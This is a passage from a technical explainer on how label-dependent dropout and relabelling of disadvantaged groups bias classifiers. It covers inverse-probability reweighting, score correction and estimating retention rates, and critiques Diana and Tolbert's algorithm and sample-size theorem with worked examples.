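| Data and disadvantaged group | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | All group's positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
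| Adult: women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS: African-American defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Crime: non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Folktables employment data: non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit: people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| NIH chest X-rays: women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
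| Fitzpatrick17k skin images: dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In most rows, removing the group hardly changed the gap. Adult by gender was an exception, but only when no women were left. Removing 80% of the women still left well over a thousand to learn from, and the gap rose by only 0.01. Removing them all reduced the true positive rate for women from 53% to 41%, while the rate for men stayed at about 62%. With random forests, the rate for women fell further, from 54% to 34%.

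Removing unmarried people from the Adult data had the opposite effect. With random forests, the true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 35% to 51%. This is probably because 45% of married people in the data had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people was more likely to predict a high income for anyone.

Some of the small data sets could not have revealed a moderate change. For German credit, for example, the original gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten repetitions. The null results on Folktables and COMPAS are more convincing because the gaps there varied much less.

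Relabelling did far more harm than deletion. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the women with positive labels in the Adult data as negative, the gap rose to 0.21, as large as when they deleted every woman. Relabelling all the women with positive labels reduced the true positive rate for women to 5%.

These results do not conflict with the harm in the 300-person example. Ceccon and colleagues removed positive and negative examples at the same rate, which leaves P(y | x) within the group unchanged, and they did not test label-dependent dropout. Their relabelling experiments come closer, because relabelling also lowers the apparent chance that a member of the group is positive. At the extreme, the data contain no positive examples from the group, whether its positives are all missing or all labelled negative.

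At lower rates, relabelling does more damage than dropout, because each relabelled person also adds a negative example. In the 300-person example, losing two-thirds of the positives leaves 67 positives and 100 negatives, an apparent positive rate of 40%. Relabelling two-thirds of them leaves 67 positives and 233 negatives, or 22%. Favier and colleagues describe label bias as changing the apparent probability linearly, and dropout as multiplying the odds. If more than half of a group's positives have the wrong label, even someone certain to be positive appears more likely to be negative than positive. Dropout has that effect only if it removes every positive example. The relabelling results therefore probably overstate what label-dependent dropout would do at the same rate.

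Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether including a group helps when some of its labels are wrong. When 20% of the group's positives were mislabelled, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller equal-opportunity gap in six of the eight pairings. Most of these differences were well within the variation between repetitions. The clearest was for unmarried people in the Adult data, whose exclusion reduced the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The results show that adding mislabelled people often fails to help them, but are much weaker evidence that excluding them is better. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest that developers with little good data on a disadvantaged group should use it first for testing.

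### Can the model tell the groups apart?

The gap after relabelling varies widely, from 0.67 on the Crime data to 0.09 on Folktables. Much of this variation seems to depend on how well a person's other features predict their group, even though the models never saw the sensitive attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to predict group membership from those features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four pairings with scores above 0.9 had the four largest gaps when all positives were relabelled. They also included all three pairings in the table where removing the whole group made a statistically significant difference to the gap.

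When a model cannot identify the group, the damage may spread to everyone. On COMPAS, where the AUC was only 0.69, relabelling every positive African-American defendant slightly reduced the gap between the groups, to 0.15. But the true positive rate for white defendants fell from 85% to 22%, so the model was failing both groups, which could not be seen from the gap alone.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medical images. In each data set, the researchers mislabelled a random 25% of one group's positive examples and compared ten disease classifiers trained on these labels with ten trained on the originals. Where the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. The mislabelled positives were a small share of the population, so the model could still learn the right pattern from the other group.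 As the groups became easier to separate, accuracy fell further for the group with the wrong labels.

Removing people regardless of outcome matters in some data sets and not in others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured pictures of digits. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

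Groups that were rare or poorly served in the original training set did not consistently benefit most from a larger share of the data. How differently the model represented the groups internally was a better predictor of which ones did. Neural networks convert each input into a list of numbers before making a prediction. The researchers compared the distributions of these numbers for two groups with the same true label, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

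They proved that if this distance is at most ε and both models use the same internal representation, changing the groups' shares changes accuracy within a group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The bound is loose in practice. For red and green digits, the measured distance was about 0.08, which would allow a change of 16 percentage points, but the experiment found almost none. The correlations observed when the researchers retrained entire models are more informative. Distance and sensitivity to a group's share had a correlation between 0.33 and 0.93, depending on the data and training method.

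Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern in two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, one trained on images with text and the other on images alone. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect. Balancing it by the type of X-ray procedure or the angle of view raised average accuracy within groups by two or three percentage points. The researchers caution that their groups were coarse, so finding no effect for white versus non-white patients does not rule out an effect for a particular ethnic group.

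Other recent experiments support that caution, showing that a group's size in the data is a poor guide to how well a model will serve it. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) trained face-detection models with one ethnic group left out at a time. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces made little difference, but leaving out Black faces made the model worse at detecting them. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared medical assistants that combine image and language models, using a chest X-ray collection with more than twice as many white patients as Black patients. The assistants almost always performed best for Black patients.

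A model's accuracy can also depend on which members of a group are missing. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) tested this in face recognition by removing half of the people in one ethnic group from the training data. For the African group, accuracy differed by nearly three percentage points depending on whether the most or the least representative half was kept.

*The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) compares ways of handling blank fields, including deleting every record that has one, which removes people from the data. Deletion gave the fairest results on average. Fairness was not significantly affected by whether the blanks were random, more common in the disadvantaged group or dependent on the missing value itself. However, the blanks were in the features and did not depend directly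 on the outcome. Like most of the experiments on group size, this one does not show what happens when a group mainly loses its positive examples.

### Test data with the same people missing

Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm because they kept complete test sets. An ordinary test set is missing the same kinds of people as the training data. Suppose the same filter reduces another 300 people like those in the original example to 67 positives and 100 negatives, and a developer tests two rules on those who remain.

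| Rule | Error on the filtered test set | Error on all 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 60% | 33% |
| Reject everyone | 40% | 67% |

The filtered test set reverses the ranking of the two rules, so a developer who chooses the rule that is more accurate on that set will choose the wrong one. Checking the model's probabilities would not reveal the problem either, because the model gives each person a 40% chance of being positive and 40% of the people in the test set are positive.

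Comparing true positive rates across groups would reveal the problem, as long as retention depends only on group and outcome. The positives who remain are then a random sample of their group's positives, so they give the correct true positive rate. In this example, the rate would be zero for group B, which should alarm any developer who checks it. This check can fail too if the filter mainly removes positives with certain features, such as high grades.

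Demographic parity is less reliable, because a filtered test set can make a correct classifier look unfair. In the 600-person version of the example, the best classifier accepts half of group B. After filtering, about 167 of the people it accepts and 233 of those it rejects remain, so it appears to accept only 42% of the group. Favier and colleagues proved that more data does not remove this problem. Suppose two groups have equal base rates, but one loses mainly positive examples while the other loses nobody. A model with the correct probabilities for everyone will show a demographic parity gap on the filtered data, unless the features carry no information about the outcome in the group that lost members.

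Researchers can measure these errors by creating the dropout themselves. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software that can remove positive examples from one group in the training data, then compare a model's results on the biased data with its results on untouched test data. The tool treats the original data set as unbiased, and Ceccon and colleagues likewise used random samples of the original data as their complete test sets. If people were already missing from the original data, they are missing from these test sets too. COMPAS, for example, contains only people the police arrested, so no test set drawn from it can show how a model would perform on people who committed similar offences but were never caught.

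## How does reweighting work when the dropout rates are known?

An analyst who knows how often each kind of person stays in the data can correct both the training set and the test set. The method comes from survey statistics. When a survey is more likely to select some people than others, a plain average over-represents the people it is more likely to select. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed dividing each answer by the respondent's chance of selection. A respondent with a one-in-three chance then counts three times, for herself and for two people like her whom the survey did not reach.

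A textbook chapter, *Unequal probability sampling*, estimates a population total as Σ yₖ/πₖ, where the sum covers the people sampled, yₖ is person k's answer and πₖ is her chance of selection. The estimate is right on average because person k contributes yₖ/πₖ with probability πₖ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to yₖ. This works even if the chance of selection depends on the answer, so when the rates are known, label-dependent dropout is in principle no harder to correct than any other kind.

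Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) brought the problem into machine learning. She credits the economist James Heckman with the insight that selection probabilities can correct a model, though his 1979 procedure applied only to linear regression. Her theorem covers any classifier and any measure of loss, but it assumes that selection depends only on the features. If selection also depends on the label, she wrote, "we cannot hope to learn a mapping from features to labels" without further information about what controls it. Known retention rates are that kind of information. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, used weights that can depend on both the features and the label.

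### Deriving the correction

Let z stand for a kind of person, meaning a combination of features, group and true outcome, and let β(z) be the retention rate for that kind. For a classifier h, let e(z) be 1 if h is wrong about such people and 0 if it is right. The error in the target population is

R(h) = Σ P(z) e(z).

By Bayes' rule, the share of each kind in the filtered data is

P(z | S=1) = P(z) β(z) / P(S=1),

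where P(S=1) is the overall retention rate. Now give each remaining person the weight w(z) = 1/β(z). The average weighted error on the filtered data is

Σ P(z | S=1) w(z) e(z) = Σ P(z) e(z) / P(S=1) = R(h) / P(S=1),

because β(z) cancels. The same calculation with e(z) set to 1 for everyone shows that the average weight is 1/P(S=1). Dividing one by the other removes the unknown P(S=1):

R(h) = average weighted error on the filtered data / average weight.

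In a finite sample both averages are estimates, and their ratio approaches R(h) as the sample grows.

Dividing by the average weight keeps the error rates from exceeding 100%. It doesn't change which classifier has the lowest error rate, because the average weight is the same for all of them. In the 300-person example, where β is 1/3 for positives, 67 positives and 100 negatives remain. A rule that rejects everyone makes 67 errors of weight 3, for a total weight of about 200. Dividing that by the 167 remaining people gives an error rate of 120%. Dividing again by the average weight, 1.8, gives the true error rate, 67%. Diana and Tolbert's algorithm includes this division, while Cortes and colleagues multiply every weight by P(S=1) in advance.

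Therefore, only relative retention rates matter. If a sixth of the positives and half of the negatives stay, the weights are 6 and 2, which lead to the same classifier and estimated error as weights of 3 and 1.

One of the derivation's two conditions is that every kind of person must have some chance of staying, because if none of a kind remain, there is no data to reweight. A retention rate just above zero meets this condition but gives the few who remain very large weights, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the resulting errors can become excessively large.

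The weights must also use the true rate for each kind of person, since a correct average for the group may not be enough. Suppose would-be graduates with high grades stay at a rate of 1/2 and those with low grades at 1/6. A common weight of 3 then counts those with high grades at 1.5 times their true number and those with low grades at half of theirs.

### Charging more for a missed positive

Blum and Stangl apply the idea to their model, in which only positive examples of group B drop out, by changing the cost of each mistake:

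| Person's group and true outcome | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, positive | 0 | 1/β |
| Group A, positive | 0 | 1 |
| Either group, negative | 1 | 0 |

ERM then minimises the total weight of the mistakes instead of their number. In the 300-person example, the mistakes from rejecting everyone have a total weight of 67 × 3, or about 200, and those from accepting everyone have a total weight of 100. The classifier therefore accepts them all, as it would have done with complete data. For the other 300 members of group B, whom the best classifier rejects, the total is 200 for accepting everyone and 33 × 3, or about 100, for rejecting everyone, so the classifier still rejects them. The extra weight restores the original boundary without making the classifier accept everyone.

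The same weights also correct the filtered test set, on which rejecting everyone wrongly appeared better than accepting everyone. With these weights, the error is 67% for rejecting everyone and 33% for accepting everyone, which are the true rates.

Blum and Stangl caution that the correction depends on the exact type of bias. Suppose that two-thirds of the 300 positives in the 600-person version of group B stay in the data but receive negative labels, leaving 100 labelled positives and 500 labelled negatives. Blum and Stangl then weight the positives so that the group's ratio of positives to negatives matches group A's. That ratio is one to one here, so the weight is 5. An analyst who mistook the mislabelled people for missing ones would use a weight of 3. Among the people the best classifier accepts, she would count 67 × 3 ≈ 200 positives against 233 negatives, so she would still reject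 them all.

### Weights for people in several groups

For overlapping groups, Diana and Tolbert give each negative example a weight of 1 and each positive example the inverse of the retention rate from their formula. That formula does not fit people who belong only to the named groups, so the weights can be badly wrong even when every rate is known. The table shows these weights for the people with positive labels in the earlier example with two overlapping groups.

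| Membership | Remaining | Weight from the formula | Weighted count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 100 | 1.78 | 178 | 100 |
| Only group 1 | 50 | 2.67 | 133 | 100 |
| Only group 2 | 50 | 2.67 | 133 | 100 |
| Both groups | 25 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

The weighted data contain about 544 positives instead of 400, so a classifier trained on them would accept too many people, especially those in neither group, none of whom dropped out.

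The same independence assumptions yield a correct formula, which multiplies the retention rate by one more factor for each group a person does not belong to. That factor is the retention rate among positive people outside the group divided by the overall rate β₀, which is 0.5625 here. Of the 200 positive people outside group 1, 150 remain, a rate of 0.75, and the rate outside group 2 is the same. For people in neither group, the formula gives 0.5625 × (0.75/0.5625)² = 1, which is correct because all of them stayed.

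### Correcting the scores after training

An analyst can also leave the training alone and correct the model's output. Dropout among positives multiplies their group's odds by β, so dividing the odds by β reverses it. If p′ is a score from a model trained on filtered data, the corrected probability is

p = p′ / (p′ + β(1 − p′)).

In the 300-person example, p′ is 0.4 and β is 1/3, so p = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67, the true share of positives. The equivalent cut-off for the original scores is β/(1 + β), or 1/4 here.

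In log-odds, the correction adds the constant ln(1/β) to every score, or about 1.1 when β is 1/3. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* points out that for logistic regression, this amounts to changing the model's intercept. If only group B lost people, only group B's intercept should change, so the model needs a separate term for the group.

The same paper shows that Platt scaling, a popular alternative, cannot reproduce this correction. Platt scaling uses unfiltered labelled data to fit a logistic curve that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. Even if the original model is perfect for the filtered data, the curve has the wrong shape. Fitting the curve to the log-odds of the scores instead solves the problem.

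An analyst who knows the true base rate does not need β. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) multiply the score for each class by that class's true share divided by its share in the training data, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the 600-person version of group B, half the people are positive, but only a quarter of those in the filtered data are. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the positive class and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for the negative class, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. This assumes that filtering does not change the distribution of features within either class.

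They tested the method on simulated data, training a neural network on 500 examples of each of two classes and applying it to test sets with different class proportions. When the first class made up only 10% of the test set, correcting for the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it made up 40%, much closer to the 50% in the training data, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 90.6%.

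### When the two corrections differ

Weighting the training data and correcting the scores give the same probabilities if the model can fit each group's pattern exactly and has enough data. The results can differ when the model is too simple.

For example, the model that cannot tell the 300 members of group B from 300 similar members of group A gives everyone a score of 57% when trained on 267 positives and 200 negatives. Dropout lowered that score only slightly, because group A lost nobody. Applying the formula to group B would raise its scores to 80%, which is too high. Weighting gives 400 positives and 200 negatives, so the model learns the correct 67%. Weighting also requires group membership only in the training data, whereas correcting scores by group requires it for every new person.

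Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, nonetheless recommends training on the data as they are and adjusting decisions afterwards. He argues that changing the balance of positives and negatives has little effect on how standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a new balance changes only its estimate of the base rate. The balance also has little influence on how decision trees choose their splits, and none under one splitting rule he analyses.

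Pruning, which removes branches that seem unhelpful, is an exception. Elkan notes that common pruning methods are highly sensitive to the balance of classes and may reduce a tree to a single node when one class is rare. In the 600-person example, one half of group B is 40% positive in the filtered data and the other is 14% positive. Both figures are below 50%, so separating the halves does not reduce the number of errors, and pruning may merge them. Everyone in both halves then gets a score of 25%, which the formula corrects to 50%. With weights, the halves are 67% and 33% positive, so pruning keeps the split.

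Dropout that depends only on recorded features leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so the scores need no correction. Weights then matter only for models that also depend on how common each kind of person is. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult data by making people under 30 nine times as likely as others to enter the training set. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew. For a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes, the gap persisted. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, the error rose as the biased sample grew.

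### Resampling instead of weighting

If a learning program does not accept weights, the analyst can change the data instead. She can include each of the 67 positives three times, or keep all the positives and a random third of the negatives. Both versions have two positives for every negative, as the original 300 people did. Zadrozny recommends a version of the second approach that keeps each record with a probability proportional to its weight.

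Deleting records wastes information. In the example, it would discard 67 of the 100 negatives. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation* (2024), which addresses data with a rare outcome, reports that weighting typically does slightly better than deletion, especially when data are scarce.

Resampling can do better when a model learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts it a little after each example or small batch. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the two methods have the same average loss, but that weighting can make the individual adjustments much more erratic. An and colleagues resample without deleting any data, by drawing new examples at each step in the population's proportions. In their toy example, one group makes up 60% of the population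 but 10% of the data, so each of its members has a weight of 6. The model has a single parameter that can settle at either of two values, one better than the other. With a large step size, their formulas imply that the expected squared distance from the better value grows by 30% per step under weighting and shrinks by 45% under resampling.

Tree-based models can also respond differently to the two methods. Liu rebalanced data sets for ensembles of decision trees and measured calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Deleting examples of the common class raised the error from 0.052 to 0.186, while copying examples of the rare class raised it to 0.064 and class weights to only 0.058. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data. Dropout correction, however, is meant to shift the probabilities, and the weights seem to have shifted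 them little. This is probably because deep trees keep splitting until each final branch contains only one label. Tripling the weight of the people in such a branch doesn't change its prediction. In shallower trees, the final branches mix positives and negatives, so weights can change the predictions.

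## Can dropout rates be learned from a small complete sample?

Analysts seldom know the retention rates that these weights require. In *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Fair Classification*, Tolbert and Diana (2023) proposed estimating the rates by comparing the large filtered sample with a small complete one. The June 2024 revision, which lists Diana first, changed the algorithm and its mathematical guarantee.

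Comparing the records with a small complete sample gives the retention rate for the college whose records show 25 graduates and 75 non-graduates from one group. Suppose only would-be graduates go missing, and the complete sample shows that half of the group graduates. The full group must then include 75 would-be graduates, as many as there are non-graduates. The records contain 25 of them, so the retention rate for would-be graduates is 1/3.

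### From two base rates to a retention rate

Let pᵢ be the base rate of group i in the complete sample and qᵢ its base rate in the filtered sample. If only positive examples drop out, a fraction pᵢβᵢ of the group stays as positives and a fraction 1 − pᵢ stays as negatives, so

qᵢ = pᵢβᵢ / (pᵢβᵢ + 1 − pᵢ).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms in βᵢ gives pᵢβᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = qᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and therefore

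1/βᵢ = pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The right-hand side is the odds of a positive outcome in the complete sample divided by the odds in the filtered sample.

Suppose 400 people in a group of 1,000 are positive, so the base rate is 40%. If the filter keeps 200 of the positives and all 600 negatives, the base rate falls to 200/800, or 25%. The formula gives (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.6) = 2, so β is 0.5 and each remaining positive should count twice.

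Dividing one base rate by the other gives 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, which overstates the fraction of positives who remain, 0.5. Losing 200 positives also shrinks the group from 1,000 people to 800, so the share of positives falls proportionally less than their number.

The formula uses only each person's group and outcome, so the complete sample needs no other features. Even a published table of graduation rates by group could supply the pᵢ, as long as it describes the population the filtered sample came from.

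If negative examples drop out too, the formula gives the retention rate of positives divided by that of negatives. If the filter keeps 100 of the 400 positives and 300 of the 600 negatives, the base rate in the retained data is again 25% and the estimate is again 0.5, which is 1/4 divided by 1/2. Weights based on this ratio still restore the group's balance of positives and negatives, but not its size relative to other groups.

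### How small can the complete sample be?

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on n, the number of group members in the complete sample. If the filtered sample is large enough that its own error is negligible, the standard error of ln(1/β) is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). The table applies this approximation to the group with a base rate of 40% and a retention rate of 0.5. A flexible model trained with the estimated weight would accept anyone whose true chance of being positive is above the threshold in the last column.

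| Group members in the complete sample | 95% range for the weight (true value 2) | Resulting cut-off (correct value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 to 3.0 | 60% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.3 | 53% to 47% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 51% to 49% |

Without correction the cut-off would be 67%, so even 100 complete records would usually bring it closer to 50%. A thousand would be enough for most purposes.

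Dropout rates are much harder to learn for small groups with rare outcomes. If a group has 78 people in the complete sample and a base rate of 10%, only about eight of them have the outcome, and the 95% range for the weight runs from about half its true value to about twice. For people in several groups, the weight is the product of several such estimates, so their errors can compound.

### The algorithm

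The 2024 version of the algorithm has five steps:

1. From the complete sample, estimate the base rate pᵢ of each group and the overall base rate p₀.
2. From the filtered sample, estimate the corresponding rates qᵢ and q₀.
3. Calculate 1/βᵢ for each group with the formula above, and estimate β₀, the retention rate of all positives, as q₀/p₀.
4. Give each negative example a weight of 1. Give each positive example that belongs to the groups in I a weight of β₀^(|I|−1) / ∏βᵢ, where the product runs over those groups.
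5. Choose the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the filtered sample, after dividing by the average weight.

The weight in step 4 is the inverse of the retention formula that Diana and Tolbert derive from their independence assumptions.

The algorithm uses the complete sample only to estimate the dropout rates. It trains the classifier on the filtered sample alone and does not use any features the analyst may have for people in the complete sample. Tolbert and Diana count it as an advantage that the analyst can apply the estimated rates to later batches of filtered data, but this works only while the filter stays the same.

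### Two errors in the weights

Step 3 incorrectly estimates β₀ by dividing the base rate after dropout by the base rate before it. In the group where the base rate falls from 40% to 25%, this gives 0.625 instead of 0.5. The estimate is always too high when positives have dropped out, because it equals the true β₀ divided by the share of all people who remain, which is 80% here.

This error doesn't affect the weights of people in exactly one group, because β₀ cancels out. Estimating β₀ as 0.625 instead of 0.5 would make the weight 25% too high for people in two groups and 56% too high for people in three. For people in no group, the weight is 1/β₀, so it would be 1.6 instead of 2.

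But if people who belong to no group never drop out, their correct weight is 1, not 1/β₀. Overestimating β₀ then happens to bring the algorithm's weight closer to 1.

The earlier example with two overlapping groups shows the combined effect. It had 400 positive people, 100 in each combination of memberships, and each group a person belonged to halved their chance of staying. If we add 400 negatives, also 100 in each combination, and all of them stay, the base rate is 50% in the complete data and 225/625, or 36%, in the filtered data. Step 3 therefore estimates β₀ as 0.72, but its true value is 0.5625.

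| Membership | Correct weight | Weight from the algorithm | Weighted count of positives (true count 100) | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with the algorithm's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 1 | 1.39 | 139 | 50% | 42% |
| Only group 1, or only group 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 133 | 67% | 43% |
| Both groups | 4 | 5.12 | 128 | 80% | 44% |

The cut-offs assume a model flexible enough to fit each combination separately, and the correct cut-off is 50% in every row. For people in both groups, the algorithm reduces the error from 30 percentage points, with no weights, to 6. For people in neither group, it introduces an error, because the unweighted data already gave the correct cut-off. With the algorithm's weights, every cut-off is somewhat too low, so the classifier accepts too many people.

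The latest version of the paper still contains both errors. The 2023 version used β₀ in its weights but did not explain how to estimate it, so the faulty estimate was added in a revision. The weight of 1/β₀ for people in no listed group was there from the start. *Emily Diana*, a bibliography of her work up to 2025, lists the paper only as a preprint, with no later edition that might have corrected either error.

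Both errors are easy to fix. The odds formula that works for each group also works for the whole population, where it gives (0.36 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.64) = 0.5625, the true β₀. To correct the weights, the analyst can include the missing factor for each group a person does not belong to, estimating non-members' retention rates in the same way. If there are only a few combinations of group memberships, each with enough people, she can apply the odds formula directly to each combination and drop the independence assumptions.

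She can also detect the problem without knowing its cause by comparing base rates. In this example, the weighted data contain about 533 positives and 400 negatives, a base rate of 57%, while the base rate in the complete sample is 50%. With correct weights, the two rates would match, apart from sampling error.

### What the theorem guarantees

Diana and Tolbert's main theorem gives sample sizes that, they conclude, are sufficient for the weighted error of the chosen classifier to lie within ε of its true error in the target population, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the accepted chance of failure and has nothing to do with the odds ratio that earlier bore the same letter. For k groups, the number of members of group i needed in the complete sample is

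mᵢ ≥ 363(W − 1)² / (pᵢε²) × ln(4(k + 1)/δ),

where W = β₀^(k−2) / (min βᵢ)^(k−1) is meant to cap the largest weight. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/9.

Suppose there are four groups, every retention rate is 0.5, each base rate is 30%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Then W is 0.25/0.125 = 2, and the complete sample needs 363 / (0.3 × 0.01) × ln 400, or about 725,000 people in each group. The filtered sample, where the base rate is about 18%, needs 1.23 million per group, so the complete sample can be smaller but still has to be large.

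The required sample is this large mostly because the proof requires very precise estimates. The proof bounds the final error by adding up several sources of error, with a generous allowance for each. Keeping the total below 0.1 therefore requires estimating a base rate of 30% to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

The complete sample in the Adult experiment had roughly 7,800 rows in total, about a ninetieth of what the theorem requires for a single group. The good results there do not contradict the theorem, because its worst-case bound gives a sample size that is enough for every population that meets the assumptions, and smaller samples may also be enough. But the theorem does not support using 7,800 rows. Even with 7,800 people in each group, the same formula would give an ε of 0.96, which would allow the estimated error to be wrong by 96 percentage points.

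The guarantee also applies to the average error across the population. With ε at 0.1, the estimate could miss a complete failure on a group that makes up 5% of the population and still meet the guarantee.

Tolbert and Diana describe their main result as showing that the complete sample can be much smaller than the one needed to learn the model from complete data alone. A standard calculation puts this in perspective. With only complete data, Hoeffding's inequality ensures that the measured error of every classifier on offer is within ε of its true error once the sample reaches

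m = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²),

where |H| is the number of classifiers. For a million classifiers, with ε and δ as before, that is about 875 people in total. For a logistic regression with 100 coefficients, each stored in 32 bits, it is about 111,000.

One advantage of the theorem is that a more complex model, with a larger |H|, requires a larger filtered sample but not a larger complete one. By this rough count, the requirement for one group becomes the smaller number at about 650 coefficients. The theoretical case for the method is therefore strongest for large models and weak for the logistic regression that Diana and Tolbert tested. They call |H| the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is, but they count individual classifiers in their proof, which works only if the number of classifiers is finite.

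The 725,000 figure is too low. The theorem contains (W − 1)², but the substitution in the proof produces W², which raises the figure to 2.9 million. When there is no dropout, W is 1, so the published formula would imply that a sample of zero people is enough. The proof also underestimates how errors accumulate when estimates are multiplied. If four estimates are each 1% too high, their product is about 4% too high, but the proof allows for only 1%. Correcting this could increase the required sample up to sixteenfold.

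More data cannot fix the faulty weights. The 800-person example satisfies all the independence assumptions, but a rule that rejects everyone has a weighted error of 57% and a true error of 50%, no matter how large the samples are. If that is the only rule considered, the theorem is false for any ε below about 0.07. With corrected weights, a similar theorem should hold, though with different constants.

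Diana and Tolbert then argue that the algorithm finds a classifier nearly as good as the best one available, a property known as agnostic PAC learnability. Their reasoning holds if the error estimates are sound, because when every classifier's estimated error is within ε/2 of its true error, the one with the lowest estimate is at most ε worse than the best.

### Experiments on three data sets

Diana and Tolbert tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and ACS Employment, the data sets they had used to check independence. They simulated dropout by removing positive examples from the groups at random rates. They kept 20% of the training data complete to estimate those rates, trained logistic regression models, and repeated the process with 100 random seeds.

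They compared the reweighted model with one trained on the filtered data without weights and with an "unbiased" benchmark trained on data without dropout. Two other models used standard remedies for data in which one class is rare. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds artificial examples of the rarer class, each placed between a real example and one of its near neighbours. Random undersampling deletes examples of the more common class.

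On the Adult dataset, Diana and Tolbert report that the reweighted model's median accuracy was close to the benchmark's in all five groups: women, Black people, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Eskimos, and people of other races. The unweighted model was less accurate in each. SMOTE slightly outperformed no correction for women and Pacific Islanders but did not match reweighting. Undersampling's results varied widely across seeds, and it had the lowest median accuracy for women.

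The pattern was similar in the seven ACS groups. Reweighting came close to the benchmark in all of them, including small ones such as Alaska Natives and Native Hawaiians. SMOTE improved on the unweighted model for Asian people, but its results for Black people varied considerably. The appendix charts all of these comparisons, along with precision (the share of accepted people who are truly positive), recall (the true positive rate) and the F1 score, which combines the two. The charts show which method did better but not exactly by how much, because they have no printed values.

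The results are good evidence that the estimation works when the dropout has the form the method assumes. The reweighted models performed well even though race and sex are not fully independent in these data sets and the published weights are faulty. The two-group example suggests why, since the cut-off there can be wrong by 30 percentage points without weights but is wrong by only 6 to 8 with the faulty ones.

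Diana and Tolbert removed positives at random within each group, so the positives who remained were representative of those removed. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about other forms of dropout. If a real filter mainly removes applicants with low grades, or works differently at different times, an experiment of this design would not reveal the damage.

The comparison with SMOTE and undersampling was also uneven, because only the reweighted model had information from complete data. Both resampling methods are usually set to produce equal numbers of positives and negatives, whatever the true proportions. In the group of 1,000 people, the filter leaves 200 positives and 600 negatives. SMOTE would add 400 artificial positives, and undersampling would delete 400 negatives. Either way, half of the data would be positive, although the true base rate is 40%. A flexible model trained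 on that data would accept anyone with more than a 40% chance of being positive. Giving each remaining positive a weight of 2 would restore the true ratio of 400 positives to 600 negatives.

Resampling a whole data set also does little to correct differences between groups. It raises everyone's odds by about the same factor, so a group that lost more of its positives than others remains at a disadvantage. A fairer test would have supplied the resampling methods with each group's true base rate and resampled each group to match it.

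The most important missing comparison is with a model trained only on the small complete sample, which would need no assumptions about who drops out. None of the models in the appendix is described as trained this way. Such a model would have about 7,800 rows on Adult and more than 30,000 on ACS Employment, which is plenty for a logistic regression with a moderate number of features. It might have matched the reweighted model on both. On COMPAS, the complete sample had fewer than 1,000 rows, so the filtered data had more to contribute. Without this comparison, the experiments show that reweighting beats ignoring the dropout, but not that the filtered data helps an analyst who already has a complete sample.

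In the Adult experiment, a group that makes up 1% of the data would have about 78 people in the complete sample of 7,800. With so few people, the group's estimated weight can easily be off by a factor of two.

### Using features to estimate the weights

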